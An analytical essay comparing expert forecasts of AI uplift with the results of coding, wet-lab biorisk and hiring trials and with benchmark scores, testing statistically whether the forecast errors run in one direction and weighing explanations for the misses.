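Experts had forecast that risk would increase fivefold if a model matched top virologists on the VCT. A model later did so, but a similar panel then gave the same 0.3% estimate as before. A registered forecast is useful for decisions only if someone revisits it when its condition is met and either acts on it or explains why it no longer holds.

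Righetti has a stake in the question because he co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study behind the biorisk survey, and was a senior author of the wet-lab trial. The institute also helped him run a forecasting survey for his risk model. These roles give him unusual knowledge of how forecasts and trials relate, but they mean that his model, the two surveys and the trial are not fully independent evidence about the risk.

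## Do the errors run in one direction, and why?

The comparisons so far suggest that people expect too much help from current models and expect high test scores to come later than they do. The table lists the scored comparisons and one that is still open. It leaves out after-the-fact estimates and predictions made by a single person.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Forecast | Result (95% interval) | Forecast was | Could the margin of error explain it? |
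|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, coding trial | Change in time with AI | −24% | +19% (+2 to +39) | Too high | No |
| 88 experts, coding trial | Change in time with AI | −38% to −39% | +19% (+2 to +39) | Too high | No |
| 77 forecasters, wet-lab trial | Success without AI | 12% | 6.6% (3 to 15) | Too high | Yes |
| 77 forecasters, wet-lab trial | Gain from AI | +15 points | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) | Too high | No in points, yes as a ratio |
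| Planners of the wet-lab trial | Gain from AI | +21.6 points | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) | Too high | No in points, yes as a ratio |
| 173 recruiters, hiring trial | Change in job offers | None | +1.0 point (0.5 to 1.6) | Too low | No |
| 173 recruiters, hiring trial | Change in retention after an offer | None | +2.5 points (−0.7 to +5.8) | Too low | Yes |
| Biorisk survey | Date a model matches the best virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too late | Not applicable |
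| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Chance of each of four AI results | 2% to 20% | All four happened | Too low | Not applicable |
| Expert panel | Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low | Not applicable |
| Expert panel | METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too low | Not applicable |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close | Not applicable |
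| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high | Not applicable |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low | Not applicable |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low | Not applicable |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close | Not applicable |
| *AI 2027* | Pace of progress in 2025 | As in the scenario | About 65% of it | Too high | Not applicable |

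The last column applies only to trials, because a trial's estimate would change somewhat if researchers repeated it. People who forecast test scores were mostly predicting the figure that was later published.

### The exceptions

The hiring trial doesn't fit the first half of the pattern, because the recruiters expected too little of the AI. It differs from the other trials in that the AI replaced the interviewer instead of helping one, and many of the recruiters had already worked with its interviews. Either difference could be a reason to exclude the trial, but narrowing the pattern to fit the cases would leave only two trials to support it.

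*AI 2027* contradicts the second half, since progress was slower than in the scenario. It fits the first half, because it also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. But this isn't separate confirmation, because the AI Futures Project revised its estimate partly in response to METR's coding trial, which the table already includes.

In AI Digest's survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a smaller exception, and two other forecasts were nearly exact. These forecasts covered only a year, so forecasters may predict dates that are too late mainly when milestones are distant. However, the expert panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also far too low.

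### How much independent evidence there is

METR compared the forecasts of all 88 experts with the result of one coding trial. If something peculiar to that trial's 16 developers made AI look bad, it made all 88 experts look wrong together. Their forecasts therefore count as one comparison between expectation and outcome, and the developers' own forecast doesn't add a second. The forecasts of the 77 forecasters and the planners of the wet-lab trial also count as one comparison in total.

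A few comparisons can't establish much about whether forecasts err in one direction. A sign test, which ignores the size of each miss, gives the chance that all the misses would go the same way if each were equally likely to be too high or too low. For n independent misses, that chance is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% for two, 25% for three and about 6% for five. It takes six misses in the same direction to get below the usual 5% threshold.

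Forecasts of how much AI would help people were too high in two trials and too low in one. Three errors can't split more evenly than that, so they give no evidence that forecasts tend to err in one direction. If the forecasts for the next six trials were all too high, the count would be eight to one. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

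The errors in forecasts of test scores look more one-sided. If every scored question counts separately, including the near misses, ten forecasts were too low or too late and one was too high. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. But the questions aren't independent, because one burst of progress in AI can raise the scores on many tests at once. Counting each survey or tournament once leaves four, each too low on balance, and chance would put all four on the same side 12.5% of the time. Those four aren't fully independent either, because some of the same progress affected them. But they span more than three years, and the panel was too low in late 2025 after several earlier forecasts had already proved too low.

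The pattern also can't be fairly tested on the coding trial, the wet-lab trial and the biorisk survey, because they are the striking cases that suggested it. Of the other five, the tournament, the panel and AI Digest's survey fit the pattern, while the hiring trial and *AI 2027* do not. If each case had an even chance of fitting, at least three of the five would fit half the time.

Forecasters generally overestimate effects in social science, so a fifty-fifty chance that a forecast is too high may also be the wrong standard for trials. If 70% of ordinary forecasts are too high, two out of two would be too high 49% of the time even if AI were no different from any other subject.

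The large misses are still real. The coding forecasts were many standard errors from the result, so noise in the trial can't explain the gap. The sign test is about whether the next group of forecasters will err in the same direction.

### Earlier coding trials

The experts in the coding trial may have based their forecasts on earlier studies. Becker and colleagues list six, by Peng, Weber, Paradis, Cui, Gambacorta and Yeverechyahu and their colleagues. The reported gains range from 21% to 65%, which includes the experts' forecasts of 38% to 39%.

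The units differ, however. Three of the studies measured output, such as the number of code changes. Becker and colleagues list Weber's result as "65% faster" in their table but describe it in their text as a 65% rise in the rate at which people met a task's requirements. The last column below converts the gains into time savings, assuming that people who met 65% more requirements or produced 26% more output would finish the same work proportionally faster.

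| Study | Tasks | Reported gain | Approximate cut in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | Artificial | 56% faster | 56% |
| Weber | Artificial | 65% faster | 39% |
| Paradis | Artificial | 21% faster | 21% |
| Cui | Real | 26% more output | 21% |
| Gambacorta | Real | 55% more output | 35% |
| Yeverechyahu | Real | 37% more output | 27% |

The reported gains average 43% and the converted ones 33%. The forecasts fall between the two, as one would expect if the experts had roughly these studies in mind. This is weak evidence that they did, because the studies' results vary so widely that forecasts of 25% or 60% would also have fallen within their range. The economists and the machine-learning researchers gave almost the same forecast, which suggests a shared source, but nobody has reported how either group arrived at it.

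If the forecasters did rely on these studies, they had poor guides to this trial, because none of the listed studies combined real tasks, experienced developers and a measure of success fixed in advance. The studies that set artificial tasks did not use experienced developers working on code they knew well. Others did study experienced developers doing real work, but they counted output, which can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

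Copying explains the wet-lab forecasts much less well, because there was hardly anything to copy. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were short or had no more than ten participants. Forecasters might have borrowed from trials in other fields, but then the explanation is that they believed AI helps a lot in general, which is close to what needed explaining.

### Test scores and help to users

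Forecasters may also treat a model's test score as a measure of what its users can do. In April 2025, four months before Active Site arranged its forecasting survey, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored about twice the virologists' average on the VCT. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who worked on the test, told TIME the results made him a "little nervous", because almost anyone could now consult an AI virology expert that might walk them through laboratory work.

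Yet users may not get the model's full ability even on the test. The Hindustan Times reports a study by Scale AI's research division in which novices with AI scored 28% on the VCT, above the virologists' 22%. The latest models score 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have had older models, but o3 alone had already scored 44%. The study also didn't require the novices to do lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

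Something similar may have happened in coding. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a change to some of the trial's projects. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automated check of whether the code worked could therefore pass a change that a human reviewer would send back. A forecaster who relied on automated tests could easily have underestimated the work left for the developer.

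This explanation covers both halves of the pattern. Suppose someone thinks that troubleshooting a failed virology experiment is extremely hard, and that whoever can do it can teach a novice to make a virus. That person will expect models to take years to pass the test, and a model that has passed it to help a novice a lot. Both errors come from thinking the test is closer to laboratory work than it is.

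The virologists' errors are hard to explain by AI's test scores, though those scores might have impressed the other forecasters. The virologists' median forecasts implied that AI would raise novices' success by only a third, the smallest proportional gain that any group predicted. Their main error was in predicting how novices would do without AI.

Some written help also carries over to practical tasks. In Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as internet access alone does. It also says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. Only the second claim is about practical work, and it doesn't measure uplift. In Active Site's trial, a few novices also succeeded with AI, but so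 did a few without it.

### Misjudging people without AI

A forecast of uplift depends on how well people would do unaided. In the wet-lab trial, the full sample overestimated success with AI by about 22 points and success without it by about 5, so overrating unaided novices accounts for roughly a quarter of the error in the AI arm. For the virologists, the errors were about 35 and 23 points, so it accounts for about two-thirds. Overrating teams of virologists may also partly explain the biorisk survey's late date.

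In the coding trial, the mistake would have to run the other way. The experts may have underrated how quickly people work on code they have known for years. In the latter half of the trial, before developers knew whether they could use AI on a task, METR had them rate how familiar the task was and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on those that needed little looking up. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control tool Git thought that working without AI would have taken three hours longer. Another said that when someone is in charge of a specialized part of the code, there is "no way agent mode can do better than me".

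The forecasters may have overrated novices and virologists but underrated experienced programmers. This explanation is plausible, but it allows errors in both directions, so it can fit almost any result. The wet-lab trial provides much better evidence because it has separate forecasts for each arm, which let readers check the explanation. The coding experts gave only a ratio, so their forecasts don't show how fast they thought the developers were.

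### Right about the effect but early

Forecasters might have judged AI's eventual effect correctly but expected it too soon. The second coding trial by METR (2026) gives this weak support, since the returning developers seemed to be faster with AI by late 2025.

If AI's effect keeps growing, any over-forecast will eventually come true, even one of a 90% cut in time. "Right but early" is therefore only an excuse unless it comes with a date, and the experts in the coding trial were forecasting the result of a trial that was already running.

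The wet-lab forecasters made predictions for later years, and these count against the idea that their original forecast was merely premature. Before seeing the result, they expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed in 2025. If they had thought only their timing was wrong, they might have predicted 27% for a year or two later. But after the result, Parry and colleagues recorded a median forecast of 11% for 2030. The forecasters may have overreacted, but they evidently concluded that they had overestimated the effect.

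The test scores don't fit well either with the explanation that people think models are more advanced than they are. Such people would expect high scores too early, but most of the forecasts in the table were too late. The surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't show that anyone held contradictory beliefs, but it makes a general tendency to expect progress too soon an unlikely cause.

Later coding trials may not settle the question, because the work they measure is changing. Some developers told METR that they now choose different kinds of tasks when they have AI agents, and some said that the finished work differs in quality or in the amount of tests and documentation. If a developer saves an hour with AI and spends it on better tests, a comparison of completion times will show no saving.

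### Whether the trials understate the help

All these explanations depend on the trial's result being right. In his METR post, Righetti considers whether trials understate what AI can do in real life. He points out that participants are slow to learn to use a model, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

Hong and colleagues give similar reasons. Participants received brief chatbot training that included no examples from the study, and they could not do homework between sessions. Many never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Hong and colleagues add that newer tools built for biology make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences, a weak point in the trial.

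However, heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39 for using the models more (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). The first interval includes a substantial benefit, so this doesn't refute the idea. Hong and colleagues think that using AI well may take more skill than the participants had picked up, and that using it more may not be enough.

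Trials can also overstate help. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified the DNA task. It barred participants in both groups from emailing anyone or posting questions on forums. Outside the trial, a novice without AI could ask a person, which would probably reduce the advantage of having a chatbot. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

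In the coding trial, developers mostly used AI in the ordinary way, using only a few thousand tokens at a time. Becker and colleagues note that a model could instead make many attempts at once, with another model picking the best. That might have helped, but earlier studies found gains from ordinary use, so how the developers used AI doesn't explain why this result was so different.

Even if both trials understated how much AI really helps, the forecasts would still have been wrong, because forecasters were asked to predict the trial results. The understatement could explain their errors only if they answered a different question, perhaps by picturing practised users with better tools. Researchers could check this by asking for two forecasts, one of the trial result and one of how much AI would help skilled people working without the trial's restrictions.

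### Surprising misses get more attention

People hear more about a forecast that failed than about one that was roughly right. Suppose researchers collect forecasts for 20 trials, and ten are close, five are far too high and five are far too low. If only the ten big misses become known, forecasters will look much less accurate than they are, but their errors will still be evenly split between high and low. If all five of the high forecasts but only two of the low ones become known, forecasters will also look biased toward overestimating.

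The two most newsworthy stories about AI are that it helped less than everyone thought and that it beat experts years earlier than forecast. Someone who collected only those stories would find the pattern in this section even if forecasters had no bias. Selecting stories this way can't produce a forecast error as large as the one in the coding trial, but it can make that error look typical.

The best protection against selective reporting is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then report every result. AI Digest did this for test scores, and its survey's five results are less dramatic than the biorisk survey's single forecast, which gave too late a date.

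For trials, the closest equivalent is the analysis by DellaVigna and Vivalt, which included every project on the prediction platform over five years, not just the surprising ones. Forecasters still overestimated effects on average, so selective attention does not fully explain why forecasts of experiments look too high. However, a third of the projects had no results yet, and very few tested AI tools. Hong and colleagues cite this record when discussing the low success rates in their own trial, but it covers forecasts of treatment effects, not of how many people succeed without treatment.

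The table would have a fourth trial if the researchers who tested the mental-health app in Mexico published the forecasts they asked for. A forecast close to the actual result would be as informative as another large error.
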